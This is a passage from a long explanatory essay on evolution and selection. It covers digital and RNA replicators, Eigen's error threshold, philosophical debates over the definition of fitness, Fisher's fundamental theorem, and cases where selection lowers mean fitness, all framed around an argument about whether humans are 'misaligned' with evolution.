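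A shorter program takes less time to copy. *Evolving Parallel Computation* explains that this strongly favours small programs as long as all programs get about the same amount of processor time. The smallest program had 22 instructions and, according to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*, reproduced almost six times as fast as the original. Its shorter length accounts for a factor of only about 3.6, so the code must also have become more efficient, as Spiegelman's RNA did. One improvement that evolved in Tierra is what programmers call unrolling the loop. The program copies several instructions on each pass through its copying loop, so it wastes less time on counting and jumping back.

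Some programs became short by losing their copying routine and running a neighbour's instead. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that programs immune to these parasites then evolved, followed by parasites that got around the immunity. Other programs exploited the parasites for their own reproduction and drove them extinct. Their descendants could reproduce only in groups, which cheats then invaded. Ray did not write any of these behaviours into the first program.

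### Replicators from random code

Whereas Ray began with a replicator he had written himself, *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Two of the programming language's ten instructions copy a single byte from one place to another, and most of the 256 possible byte values do nothing. In every round, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one 128-byte program and separated the halves again. A program could overwrite parts of itself and its partner, but no instruction copied a whole program, and no rule rewarded programs for copying themselves.

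Programs that wrote copies of themselves over their partners took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. Once replicators start to spread, they fill at least half the memory in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the population size, as expected from repeated doubling. But they often fail to start spreading. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed a single hand-written replicator among random programs, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs. A replicator is the second program in its pair half the time, and the first program may then destroy it. This is the kind of drift that eliminates most advantageous mutations while they are still rare.

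Selection continued after the first replicators took over. In a version that used the instructions of the Z80, a real microprocessor, the first replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time. Later ones used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and they usually displaced the earlier kind.

In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no replicators appeared after billions of executions. The shortest replicator the researchers managed to write by hand was 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant of the language in which 25 bytes are enough, but replicators did not appear there either. In both languages, hand-written replicators often took over when the researchers added one, so selection would have worked if a replicator had appeared. Random bytes match a particular 25-byte string about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. Other strings may work as well, but there would have to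 be an enormous number of them for a replicator to be likely to appear by chance.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other. Runs without random mutation produced takeovers about as often as runs with it, and only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover in the first 128 rounds, when a replicator present from the start would have had time to spread. However, they could detect replicators only after a takeover. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two of the earlier authors, built a test for individual programs. It runs a program next to random bytes, runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and so on for five generations, then checks how much of the original is left.

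In this test, interacting programs produced the first replicator after an average of 5 million programs. Drawing programs completely at random took 29 million, but drawing the bytes so that half of them were instructions took only 450,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way of finding replicators, although the best random method depended on people choosing a suitable mix of bytes. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza had also found self-replicating programs by random search, in the language Lisp. Interaction does give replicators a way to spread. A replicator that never runs next to another program has nothing to overwrite with its copies, so its share of the population stays the same.

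### How accurate copying must be

The chemist Manfred Eigen showed that there is a limit to how long a replicator can be if its copies contain errors. Suppose that a sequence has L units and that each unit is copied correctly with probability q, independently of the others. A whole copy is then correct with probability q^L (q multiplied by itself L times). Suppose also that the sequence leaves σ copies, correct or not, for every one that an altered sequence leaves, that all altered sequences are equally slow, and that no further error ever restores the original. If x is the original's share of the population, then

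next share = σ q^L x ÷ (σx + 1 − x)

While the original is rare, the bottom of this fraction is close to 1, and each generation multiplies its share by about σ q^L. It can therefore spread and persist only if

σ q^L > 1

If this holds, its share settles at (σ q^L − 1)/(σ − 1). In the last section's example, σ is 4/3 and a fraction u of the copies are faulty, so the faster type's share settles at 1 − 4u.

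With a twofold advantage and a 1 per cent error rate, a sequence of 20 units settles at about 64 per cent of the population, one of 50 units at 21 per cent and one of 68 units at 1 per cent. A sequence of 69 units disappears, although it still leaves twice as many copies as its competitors. Taking logarithms gives the maximum length for small error rates:

L < ln σ ÷ (1 − q), approximately

Better copying therefore helps more than a bigger advantage. If σ goes from 2 to 10, the maximum length rises from 68 units to 229. If σ stays at 2 and errors fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the maximum length rises to 692. To maintain all 3,600 nucleotides of Qβ RNA with a twofold advantage, the enzyme could make no more than about one error in 5,200 nucleotides. For Spiegelman's 550-nucleotide strand, an error rate of one in 800 would be low enough.

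The model is too strict in one respect, since many altered copies work as well as the original. L should count only the units whose alteration makes a copy work less well. *Computational Life* points out that its programs were in any case far from the limit. At the usual mutation rate of 0.024 per cent, a replicator with a twofold advantage could have been about 2,900 bytes long, and the programs were 64 bytes long.

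For the origin of life, though, the limit creates a well-known puzzle. Accurate copying requires an enzyme, the gene for an enzyme is long, and a long gene requires accurate copying. One proposed solution is to divide the information among several short molecules that help copy one another. The network of hosts and parasites suggests that different replicators can persist together for a long time, even when they use the same nucleotides. But the network doesn't solve the puzzle, because its hosts were already about 2,000 nucleotides long and relied on the machinery of a modern bacterium to make their replicase.

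### Selection that simplifies and selection that builds

Selection started readily in these systems once copies varied and inherited their differences. It often simplified the replicators. Qβ RNA lost its genes and Tierra's programs lost most of their instructions, because both multiplied faster without them. Accurate copying allows a complicated replicator to persist, but for one to evolve, some mutations must also be improvements, and the more complicated version must leave more descendants in its environment.

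Ray doubted that ordinary computer code could supply such mutations. Computer viruses copy themselves, but he thought in 1991 that they were unlikely to evolve, because almost any random change to a normal program stops it from working. He designed Tierra's language to tolerate more mutations. It has only 32 instructions, and a program jumps to another part of its code by searching for a matching pattern instead of going to a numbered address, so the jump still works if a mutation shifts the code by one place. In Coreworld, an earlier system that was less tolerant of mutations, very simple replicators often took over. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that when Coreworld's designers added a more complex replicator, it failed to spread and eventually went extinct because of errors in its own copying.

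Mutations must also be useful one or a few at a time. The *Chapter 17 Notes* to an evolution textbook describe an experiment by Niles Lehman and Gerald Joyce on an RNA molecule that works as an enzyme. They began with a huge population in which each of 140 positions had a 5 per cent chance of being altered. Seven mutations eventually spread. Four of these increased quickly and were probably together in some molecules from the start. The other three probably arose later, in descendants of those molecules. Each specific change had a chance of about 1 in 60, so a molecule with all seven would have been about 200,000 times rarer at the start than one with the four. As with the eye in the previous section, selection first multiplied the molecules that had part of the combination, which it could do only because the four changes were useful without the other three.

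An experimental environment can favor complexity by design or by accident. Avida, a successor to Tierra, gives programs extra processor time for doing calculations unrelated to copying themselves, so a longer program can outbreed a shorter one. In the RNA experiments, the droplets may have a similar but unplanned effect. *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* (Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi, 2023) reports that two cooperating RNAs became joined in a single molecule as they evolved. The joined molecule takes longer to copy than either part, which would have been a serious handicap in Spiegelman's tubes. But joining keeps the two RNAs together when a droplet splits, whereas separate RNAs can end up in different halves.

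## Is the claim true by definition?

An easy way to find out which of several RNA strands copies best is to put them in a tube together and see which one takes over. But if "the best copier" just means the strand that takes over, then it is true by definition that the best copiers become more common. The first step of the misalignment argument would then fit any result in the tube, so it couldn't be used to predict one.

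Critics have long objected that Darwin's theory is true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* traces the phrase they attack, "survival of the fittest", to Herbert Spencer, who used it in 1864 to sum up the theory. Some biologists then defined the fittest by their reproductive success. C. H. Waddington wrote in 1968 that they are the individuals "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation" (gametes are eggs and sperm). The philosopher Karl Popper at first dismissed natural selection as pseudoscience because no observation could count against it. He later accepted it as scientifically respectable, though still untestable.

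*Much Ado about ‘N’othing*, forthcoming in *The Journal of Philosophy*, describes the problem in terms of causes. Differences in fitness are supposed to cause differences in reproduction. But if a wolf's fitness is the number of pups it raises, saying that it raised five pups because of its fitness means only that it raised five pups because it raised five pups.

On this definition, the forum commenter would be right that nobody can be misaligned with selection. People who use contraception would count as less fit if they left fewer descendants than others and fitter if they left more, so neither result could show that humans had departed from what selection favours. But a principle that fits both results doesn't help predict which to expect, and it can't explain why wolves have long legs.

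### Fitness as a propensity

The usual reply begins with a story Michael Scriven told in 1959. Identical twins live in the same environment. One dies childless when a bomb explodes or a tree falls, and the other has children. In later versions, lightning kills the first twin. Most people would call the dead twin unlucky rather than less fit. If they are right, fitness is not the same as the number of offspring an individual actually has.

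Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, proposed that fitness is a propensity, meaning a probabilistic disposition to survive and reproduce. A vase can be fragile without ever breaking, and its fragility helps explain why it shatters if somebody drops it. Similarly, an animal can be well equipped to reproduce without ever doing so.

Brandon originally measured this propensity by the expected number of offspring. Suppose a wildebeest has a 30 per cent chance of leaving no calves, 20 per cent of leaving one, 30 per cent of leaving two and 20 per cent of leaving three. Its fitness is

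0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

No wildebeest leaves 1.4 calves, and one that leaves none through bad luck still had a fitness of 1.4.

The short form of Brandon's principle of natural selection is that the fitter of two organisms will probably have more descendants, which is much like the principle from Rosenberg and Kaplan quoted earlier. His fuller wording in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a cause. If the variation among organisms is causally connected to differences in their ability to survive and reproduce, the organisms will probably differ in how much they reproduce.

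The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts that fitness differs from actual success, but he doesn't think the twins example proves it. In *Fitness and the Twins* (2019), he points out that if one twin stood on a mountain top and the other at its foot, lightning was more likely to hit the first. Even twins who stand side by side are in slightly different places. He argues that evolutionary theory doesn't depend on whether the two were equally fit, because it is about the fitness of traits rather than of particular individuals.

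He also has a practical reason for this. An individual lives only once, and estimating its fitness from that one life is like estimating a coin's bias from a single toss. But if you toss 1,000 different coins once each, the proportion of heads is a good estimate of their average bias, with a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points. Biologists can likewise estimate a trait's fitness from many animals that have it. This estimate can be wrong, which would be impossible if a trait's fitness were just the number of offspring its carriers happened to leave.

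### No single number

The expected number of offspring is a poor measure of fitness in some simple cases. A bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may have fewer grandchildren than one that hatches fewer. Counting grandchildren solves that problem, but the biologist John Gillespie showed in the 1970s that variation in offspring number can matter as well as the average.

In the standard example, every member of type A leaves two offspring in each generation. The members of type B all leave one offspring in a bad generation and all leave three in a good one, and good and bad generations are equally likely. The expected number of offspring per member is therefore two for both types. Starting from a single individual, type A has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members after ten generations, while type B has only 3⁵ = 243 if five generations are good and five are bad. Type B overtakes type A only if at least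 seven of the ten generations are good, which happens about 17 per cent of the time.

The expected size of type B after ten generations is also 1,024. All ten generations are good one time in 1,024, in which case type B reaches 59,049, and rare outcomes like this raise the average. So the two types are equally fit if fitness means the expected number of descendants, but type A is fitter if the fitter type is the one that will probably have more descendants.

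Because population growth compounds across generations, the geometric mean predicts the usual outcome better. It is √(1 × 3), or about 1.73, for type B and 2 for type A. In 1990 Brandon revised his definition to subtract some function of the variance from the expected number of offspring, with the function specified for each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gives a collection of measures for different situations rather than a definition, and that the list of further corrections is probably endless.

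Population size can also seem to matter. Suppose that each A has two offspring, while each B has either one or three with equal probability, independently of the others. If the population starts with one A and one B, the next generation has two As and either one or three Bs, so type B's share is either a third or three fifths. Its average share is 46.7 per cent, down from half, although the expected number of offspring is two for both types. If the population starts with 100 of each, type B's average share in the next generation is 49.97 per cent.

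Some philosophers have concluded from results like this that fitness cannot be a causal property of organisms, because such a property should not depend on population size, just as a vase's fragility should not depend on how many vases exist. *Much Ado about ‘N’othing* rejects that conclusion. Type B grows just as well in a small population, but its share responds unevenly to gains and losses. One B more than expected raises the share by 10 percentage points, and one fewer lowers it by almost 17. The article also denies that variance caused the result in the first example. It argues that, for a process that multiplies, "always two" should be compared with "one or four", which has the same geometric mean and the same typical growth.

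This is a reasonable way to defend the idea of fitness as a property of organisms. But fitness in this sense doesn't determine how a type's share of a small population will change, and the first step of the misalignment argument is about which types become more common.

Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a more general definition in 2013. They consider every line of descent that an individual might have, weighted by its probability, and take the average growth rate over an unlimited number of generations. If N(t) is the number of descendants after t generations, then in simplified notation

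F = exp( lim E[ln N(t)] ÷ t ), as t goes to infinity

This measure gives type A a fitness of 2 and type B a fitness of about 1.73. It also ranks an organism that always leaves one offspring above one with an even chance of leaving none or two, because the second organism's line is certain to die out eventually. But the measure assigns zero fitness to any lineage that is certain to die out eventually, even if it flourishes for a million years first.

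André Ariew and Richard Lewontin argued in 2004 that no single measure of fitness works in every case. That seems right so far, and it means that "the better copiers become more common" is not a definite claim until we specify how long the competition lasts, how large the population is, and whether good and bad luck affect everyone at once.

### What is mathematics and what is not

A critic can still object that it is trivial to say that something with a tendency to leave more offspring will probably leave more. The objection is partly right, because part of the theory is mathematics. Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, illustrate that part with an investor who puts $100 into a fund that grows by 6 per cent a year and $100 into another that grows by 2 per cent. The total grows by 4 per cent in the first year. After forty years, the faster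 fund holds about $1,029 and the slower one about $221, so the total is growing by about 5.3 per cent a year.

A theorem of the geneticist C. C. Li covers all such cases. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of the population and grows at the rate rᵢ, the overall growth rate is r̄ = Σ pᵢrᵢ. Each type's share changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), so as long as the types' own growth rates stay the same,

rate of change of r̄ = Σ rᵢpᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) = the variance of the growth rates

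At the start, each fund is 2 percentage points away from the average of 4 per cent. The variance is 0.02² = 0.0004, so the overall rate should rise by about 0.04 percentage points in the first year, and it does. The theorem holds for money, bacteria and RNA. No experiment could refute it or the Price equation, because both are mathematics. But neither implies that one type will grow faster than another, or explains why it would.

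Biologists have to find out by observation which organisms are fitter and why. In a field study, H. B. D. Kettlewell marked dark and light peppered moths, released them in polluted and unpolluted woods, and recaptured them three days later. In a simplified version that Brandon discusses, twice as many dark moths as light ones survive in a polluted wood, because birds find light moths more easily on dark tree trunks. Calling the expected number of offspring "fitness" is a definition. If dark moths make up 10 per cent of the population, leave twice as many offspring as light ones and breed true, it follows mathematically that we should expect their share to rise to about 18 per cent in the next generation. The claims that they do leave twice as many, and that birds are the reason, are empirical.

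The empirical claim could easily be false. Brandon imagines that light moths survive twice as well as dark ones as larvae. The birds would eat as many light adults as before, but the two differences would cancel and neither colour would spread.

To test such claims, biologists need some way to judge fitness other than counting offspring. Suppose past counts gave two types a fitness ratio of 7 to 3, but in the next generation they leave equal numbers of offspring. Either drift caused this or the ratio was wrong. Earlier counts don't settle which explanation is right, since drift might have produced those too. It helps to know how the animals live, such as how easily birds can see them against a dark trunk.

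The philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition of fitness starts from this sort of knowledge. He defines the fitter organism as the one whose traits better solve the "design problems" in its environment. But nobody can list all these problems, and it is hard to say what makes something a problem except that it reduces the number of descendants. The definition is therefore still partly circular, though knowledge of particular problems can provide an independent check.

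Whether inheritance can keep selection going is also an empirical matter, because heritable advantages alone are not enough. Darwin thought that offspring blend their parents' characteristics. R. A. Fisher, another founder of mathematical genetics, showed that blending would remove variation too quickly for large evolutionary changes, unless mutation rates were implausibly high or there were some other special source of new variation. If parents pair at random and each offspring is their exact average, the variance halves every generation, and less than a thousandth remains after ten generations. Genes preserve variation because parents pass them on without blending them.

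So the tautology objection is partly right. The first step of the misalignment argument is a necessary truth if it means that types with higher growth rates gain share as long as those rates last. Together with the facts about the moths, that truth can help explain what happened to them. But the claim that a particular population of replicators will undergo selection, or that selection will favour a particular trait, is substantive and could be false.

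### A cause or a summary

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober compared evolutionary theory to Newton's mechanics. On this view, selection, mutation, migration and drift are like forces that push a population in various directions, and the population's change is their combined effect. Roberta Millstein also regards selection as a cause, but as a population-level process.

The best argument for the causal view uses cases in which the same offspring counts have different explanations. Brandon describes a dense patch of plants in which one genotype grows faster after germination, shades its neighbours and produces more seeds. In his second case, two genotypes grow equally well in the same soil, but their seeds scatter at random and more seeds of one happen to land on lead-rich soil, which stunts both genotypes equally. One genotype leaves more offspring in each case, but Brandon counts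 only the first case as selection.

Biologists can tell the two apart by growing the plants together in a common garden. The fast-growing genotype still does better there, while the lead-stunted one does as well as its rival. Only the first difference can keep accumulating into an adaptation, which is why selection is worth distinguishing. A definition that covered both patches would leave that out.

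Matthen and Ariew think that selection is a statistical trend made up of many births and deaths, and that the real causes are at work in those individual events. Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017), in *Four Pillars of Statisticalism*, likewise deny that selection and drift are separate causes, each responsible for part of a change. If a fair coin lands heads twice in four tosses, the coin and the way it was tossed explain the result. They would also explain four heads, without an extra force called chance. Matthen and Ariew argue that, in the same way, a trait may spread in one population and disappear from another just like it without any extra force at work in the second.

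Their strongest argument is that selection, unlike gravity, cannot act by itself. They consider an extreme case of a favoured heterozygote, in which almost all individuals with two matching copies of the gene die at conception. If heterozygotes reproduced asexually and bred true, they would quickly take over. With ordinary sexual inheritance, half of all conceptions in every generation are still of the kinds that die. The differences in survival are the same in both cases, but their effect depends on how the gene is inherited, so selection is not a fixed push to which inheritance adds another.

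This is a serious problem for the comparison with Newtonian forces, but less so for Millstein's view, since a process can be a cause without being a force that acts alone. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that shade kills plants and that birds eat moths. Matthen and Ariew even allow that fitness may count as a cause in a probabilistic sense, but they deny that selection is a process in which each stage produces the next. *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Epiphenomenalism*, a reply to criticism by Lawrence Shapiro and Sober, adds that the statistical approach to explanation doesn't require selection and drift to be by-products with no effects of their own.

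The dispute matters for the argument's first step. Under Matthen and Ariew's most abstract definition, selection is whatever happens when parts of a population grow at different rates, so unequal copying is enough. The commenter's "it's just what's happening" is close to this definition. On the causal view, unequal copying isn't enough, because the plants on clean soil left more offspring than their rivals even though their genotype wasn't selected for.

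The statistical view also offers some support for the second step, that selection has no aim. Neither a running total of births and deaths nor the investor's account seems able to have an aim. But the causal view doesn't support the opposite conclusion, because gravity is a cause and has no aim. On both views, selection can have a direction without having an aim. The account's growth rate climbs towards 6 per cent for as long as the two funds keep growing at their own rates, though nobody set that figure as a target.

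## Does selection have an objective?

The investor's overall growth rate kept climbing because each fund grew at its own rate, regardless of the other's size. The growth rates of replicators often change as the population changes. A bush grows more slowly once its neighbours are taller, and a parasite multiplies more slowly once it has used up its hosts. Anyone who thinks selection has an objective, such as maximizing fitness, has to account for these cases too.

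### When mean fitness rises

Write fᵢ for the growth rate of type i, which serves as its fitness here, xᵢ for its share of the population and f̄ = Σ xᵢfᵢ for the mean fitness. The rule for changing shares in C. C. Li's theorem, from the previous section, still holds if the growth rates depend on who else is in the population:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

This is the replicator equation. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, derives it and splits the change in mean fitness into two terms:

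df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ(dxᵢ/dt) + Σ xᵢ(dfᵢ/dt)

The sum containing dxᵢ/dt is the effect of types gaining and losing share, and the sum containing dfᵢ/dt is the effect of changes in the types' fitnesses. As in Li's theorem, the first sum equals the variance in fitness, which can't be negative.

When fitnesses are constant, only selection changes mean fitness, so mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. This case best supports the claim that selection has an objective, because mean fitness rises towards the highest fitness present in the population, whatever the starting mix.

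But the same equation describes things that nobody would credit with an objective. As Baez points out, it covers any collection of positive quantities whose rates of change depend only on their current sizes. For example, suppose two equally full buckets are leaking, one at 10 per cent of its contents per hour and the other at 30 per cent. After ten hours, about 88 per cent of the remaining water is in the slower-leaking bucket. The "mean fitness" of the water has risen from −0.20 to about −0.12, always at a rate equal to the variance. So a process can steadily increase a quantity without having an aim.

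### What Fisher proved

In 1930, R. A. Fisher stated that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness, and he called this the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Many readers took him to mean the actual change in a population's mean fitness. Read that way, the theorem is false in general, because fitnesses can change.

George Price showed in 1972 that Fisher had meant something narrower. Steven Frank's *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009) explains that Fisher credited selection only with the effect of changes in gene frequencies. He put any change in the genes' average effects on fitness down to the environment. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, therefore restates the theorem as an equation between the part of the change that is due to selection and the *additive* genetic variance in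 fitness. To find the additive variance, one draws the straight line that best predicts individuals' fitness from how many copies of a gene version they carry, and takes the variance of the predictions. (If generations are separate, one also divides by mean fitness.)

In one of Grafen's examples, a fifth of the population has two copies of a gene version and leaves 1.2 offspring on average, two fifths have one copy and leave 1.0, and two fifths have none and leave 0.9. The mean number of offspring is 1.0. According to the theorem, selection raises it by 0.0114 in one generation. The mean actually rises by 0.0074 if the organisms mate at random, and by 0.0220 if each fertilises itself. Selection is equally strong in both cases, since the same parents leave the same numbers of offspring. The difference comes from how mating combines the genes into pairs. This pairing alone could change the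 population's average height even if everyone had equally many offspring, so it makes sense not to count it as selection.

Now suppose the environment can support only a fixed number of individuals, so mean fitness is 1 in every generation. The change in mean fitness due to selection is still 0.0114 at first, and adaptation continues as fast as before, but other changes, mainly tougher competition, exactly cancel the gain.

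Price found this disappointing. He complained of a "shifting standard" by which fitness always tends to increase yet stays about the same, and hoped somebody would find a theorem with a fixed standard. Grafen thinks no such theorem is possible, because a new competitor or a mutation in a pathogen can change what counts as good design. Frank's *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) describes the limitation similarly, stating that Fisher's equality holds if one evaluates fitness in the frame of reference of the population's initial state.

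Grafen's defence of the theorem is convincing as biology, but it weakens the case for an objective. An objective function scores every possible outcome by the same rule, whereas Fisher's theorem compares each generation with the next by the current standard, which then changes. Similarly, if exams change in difficulty from year to year, the trend in a pupil's marks is not a reliable measure of how much the pupil is learning.

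### Selection that lowers mean fitness

Selection can also make a population worse off by a standard that stays the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game, individuals meet in pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that pairs form at random, that individuals inherit their behaviour and that payoffs are growth rates. If x is the share of cooperators, then

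cooperators' fitness = 3x

defectors' fitness = 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x

mean fitness = 1 + 3x − x²

Defectors are always fitter than cooperators, by 1 + x, where x is the cooperators' share of the population, so cooperators lose share until hardly any are left. The mean payoff falls throughout, from 2.99 when 99 per cent of the population cooperates to 2.25 when half does and close to 1 when hardly any do.

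Fisher's theorem remains true throughout. When half the population cooperates, the variance is 0.56, so the replacement of cooperators by fitter defectors raises mean fitness at a rate of 0.56. But everyone also meets more defectors than before, which lowers mean fitness at a rate of 1.31, for a net fall of 0.75. Baez proves a more general relation that holds however the fitnesses depend on the population:

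Σ (dxᵢ/dt)² ÷ xᵢ = variance in fitness

The left side measures how fast the population's make-up is changing, regardless of direction. He concludes that variance in fitness causes change but not necessarily progress.

The result would be different if individuals tended to meet their own type. Suppose each individual is paired with its own type with probability r, and otherwise with a random member of the population. If r is more than ½, the cooperators' share of the population grows whatever the current mix, and selection raises the mean payoff from near 1 to near 3.

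In the hawk–dove game, which Grafen also analyses, selection can raise or lower the average number of offspring without any change in the rules. Hawks fight over a resource and doves share it. With his numbers, and before any limit on population size is applied, individuals average 6.25 offspring in an all-dove population and 3.75 in an all-hawk population. Selection leads to an even mix, with an average of 5.625. The average therefore falls as a few hawks spread among doves, and rises as a few doves spread among hawks.

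Plants compete in a similar way. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* takes an example from a textbook by Futuyma and Kirkpatrick. Some bushes in a population evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. Trunks take energy that could have gone into fruit, but a plant with a trunk still does better as long as most of its neighbours are low. Once every plant is a tree, they shade one another and still have to maintain their trunks, so they produce less fruit than the bushes did.

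Sex ratios show the same thing in real populations. A population with many females and few males would often grow fastest, yet many species have about equal numbers of each. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a textbook chapter, explains that when males are rare, a son will on average have more offspring than a daughter, so genes for having sons spread until males are no longer rare. In an experiment by Basolo, two populations of platyfish started with far more females than males and two with far more males than females, and all four quickly moved to about half and half. In many fig wasps, by contrast, a lone mother's sons mate with her daughters, so a few sons are enough, and about 95 per cent of newborn wasps are female.

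### Going round in circles

Sotala's other textbook example is about bacteria. Those that make both a toxin and its antidote can kill competitors that make neither. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria that make only the antidote take over. Once the toxin is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, and bacteria that make neither take over. Making the toxin is then an advantage again.

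Rock-paper-scissors follows this pattern. In the simplest model, each type gets 1 against the type it beats, −1 against the type that beats it and 0 against its own. The gains and losses cancel, so mean fitness is always zero. Yet under the replicator equation, the three types' shares cycle in a closed loop unless they start out equal.

No objective function can fit this behaviour. Suppose a fixed rule scored every possible make-up of the population, and selection always raised the score. After one full cycle, the score would have to be higher than at the start. But the population is back where it started, so its score must be the same. According to Grafen, people pursued the idea that fitness was such a score in the 1950s and 1960s. Fitness does always rise in some models, but the cycle shows that no score can always rise in every model.

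### Genes that harm their carriers

Selection doesn't always raise mean fitness, and it doesn't always improve individual organisms either, because a gene can spread at the expense of the organisms that carry it. An animal with two different versions of a gene normally passes each to half its sperm or eggs, but some versions get into more than half. In male mice with one copy of the T-allele, for example, the allele kills sperm that don't carry it.

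LibreTexts gives a simple model. A version D ends up in a fraction α of the sperm and eggs of individuals with one copy. If D makes up a share p of all copies of the gene, and q = 1 − p, its share in the next generation is

p′ = (w₂p² + 2αw₁pq) ÷ w̄

where w₁ and w₂ are the fitnesses of individuals with one and two copies of D, compared with 1 for those with none, and w̄ is the mean. Suppose that one copy lowers fitness by 5 per cent and two copies lower it by 90 per cent. If transmission is fair (α = 0.5), D disappears. If α = 0.9, D becomes about 1.7 times as common in each generation while it is rare, and it eventually settles at 89 per cent of all copies. Mean fitness is then only 28 per cent of what it was before D appeared, and no individual is better off for carrying it.

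Genes in the same body can also work against each other. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, the gene Dox lies on the X chromosome and stops sperm with a Y chromosome from developing, so males that carry it have more than 80 per cent daughters. A copy of Dox later ended up on a non-sex chromosome and evolved into Nmy, which blocks Dox. Nmy spread because its carriers had sons in a population that was short of males.

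A human example involves mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. They have their own DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, so selection doesn't remove mitochondrial mutations that harm only men. One woman who arrived in Quebec City in 1669 carried a mutation that makes some of its carriers, mostly young men, lose their sight. Male carriers have had about 65 per cent of the fitness of other men, while female carriers have had about the same fitness as other women. Over 290 years the mutation has become slightly more common. The increase could be due to chance, but selection has not removed the mutation.

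### Fitness as a measure

Sotala thinks that people who say evolution optimised humans for fitness have mistaken a measure for a target. He imagines breeding peppered moths and favouring light ones. Of his 100 moths, 36 have two copies of the light version of a colour gene, 48 have one light and one dark copy, and 16 have two dark copies. He breeds the moths that look light enough to him, which are all 36 with two light copies, 36 of the mixed moths and 8 of those with two dark copies. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, the 120 light copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. The fitness of the light version is therefore 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45, and that of the dark version is 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5.

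It would be odd to say that he was optimising the moths for fitness. He was breeding for lightness, and the two numbers show how strongly he favoured it. If he had preferred dark moths, the dark version would have had the higher fitness. Sotala then replaces the breeder with birds that eat the more visible moths. The calculation stays the same, so he thinks it is again more accurate to say that selection was for a colour. In England that colour was first light, then dark when soot blackened the trees, then light again when the air became cleaner. On his view, evolution has selected for many different traits at different times, and fitness only measures how strongly. (He also draws conclusions about AI, which belong to "Evolution as an analogy for training AI".)

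He is right that fitness was not the breeder's target. But lightness was a target only because the breeder liked it, and birds have no preference about the colour of the next generation of moths. In the wild, colour was a selection criterion, a property that determined which variants the process kept without anyone aiming at it.

Fitness is also more useful than a measure of strength. A moth that lays more eggs may die sooner, and knowing that selection favours both eggs and survival doesn't tell us which trade-off will spread. Grafen thinks the real achievement of Fisher's theorem is its accompanying definition of fitness, which specifies how much survival at a given age is worth in offspring. Light wings, dark wings and large clutches all spread because they increase fitness, so biologists can use fitness to predict which trait will spread next.

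### Organisms that look like maximisers

Biologists who study animal behaviour often go further and treat an animal as if it were trying to maximise its fitness. Grafen separates this idea from the claim that selection improves fitness. He argued for it in a series of papers he calls the Formal Darwinism project, which connects equations for gene frequencies with an imaginary problem in which each organism chooses the available strategy with the highest fitness. If every organism has solved this problem, selection produces no expected change in gene frequencies, and no available alternative would spread. Conversely, if selection produces no expected change and no alternative could spread, every organism has solved the problem. If some organisms do better than others, gene frequencies change according to their covariance with that success.

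If this works, it explains why wings and eyes look designed without assuming that selection has a goal. Only the organisms appear to have one.

However, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* (2014), Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte object that Grafen's results hold even under severe genetic and developmental constraints. If a species of moth can only produce grey wings, for example, grey is trivially its best available colour, however easily birds can see it. The results therefore don't show that selection will produce well-adapted organisms. In *Natural Selection and the Maximization of Fitness* (2016), Jonathan Birch concludes that neither Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's project establishes a biologically significant principle of maximisation. He suggests looking for principles that hold under particular conditions, then checking that those conditions held when a given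 trait evolved.

Birch's advice seems sound, because the exceptions are familiar. Grafen himself mentions sickle-cell anaemia as an obvious limit to what selection can achieve. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. Parents who each have one copy can have children with two copies or none, so where malaria is common, selection maintains a gene that makes some children ill in every generation.

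In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as an agent with a goal and treating selection as an agent, the "Mother Nature" who chooses among variants. He thinks the first can be legitimate if the organism's traits work together towards a single goal. This condition fails to the extent that genes such as Dox and Nmy work against each other. He is much more sceptical about treating selection itself as an agent, which the second step of the misalignment argument rejects.

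### A direction is not a ranking

Cannell argues that evolution has a goal, in a broad sense. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, he describes optimisation as a process that uses energy to push a population of replicators away from randomness in some direction. He calls that direction the process's utility function, a term that usually means a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. He thinks the direction of genetic evolution is the fitness of replicators in their current environment.

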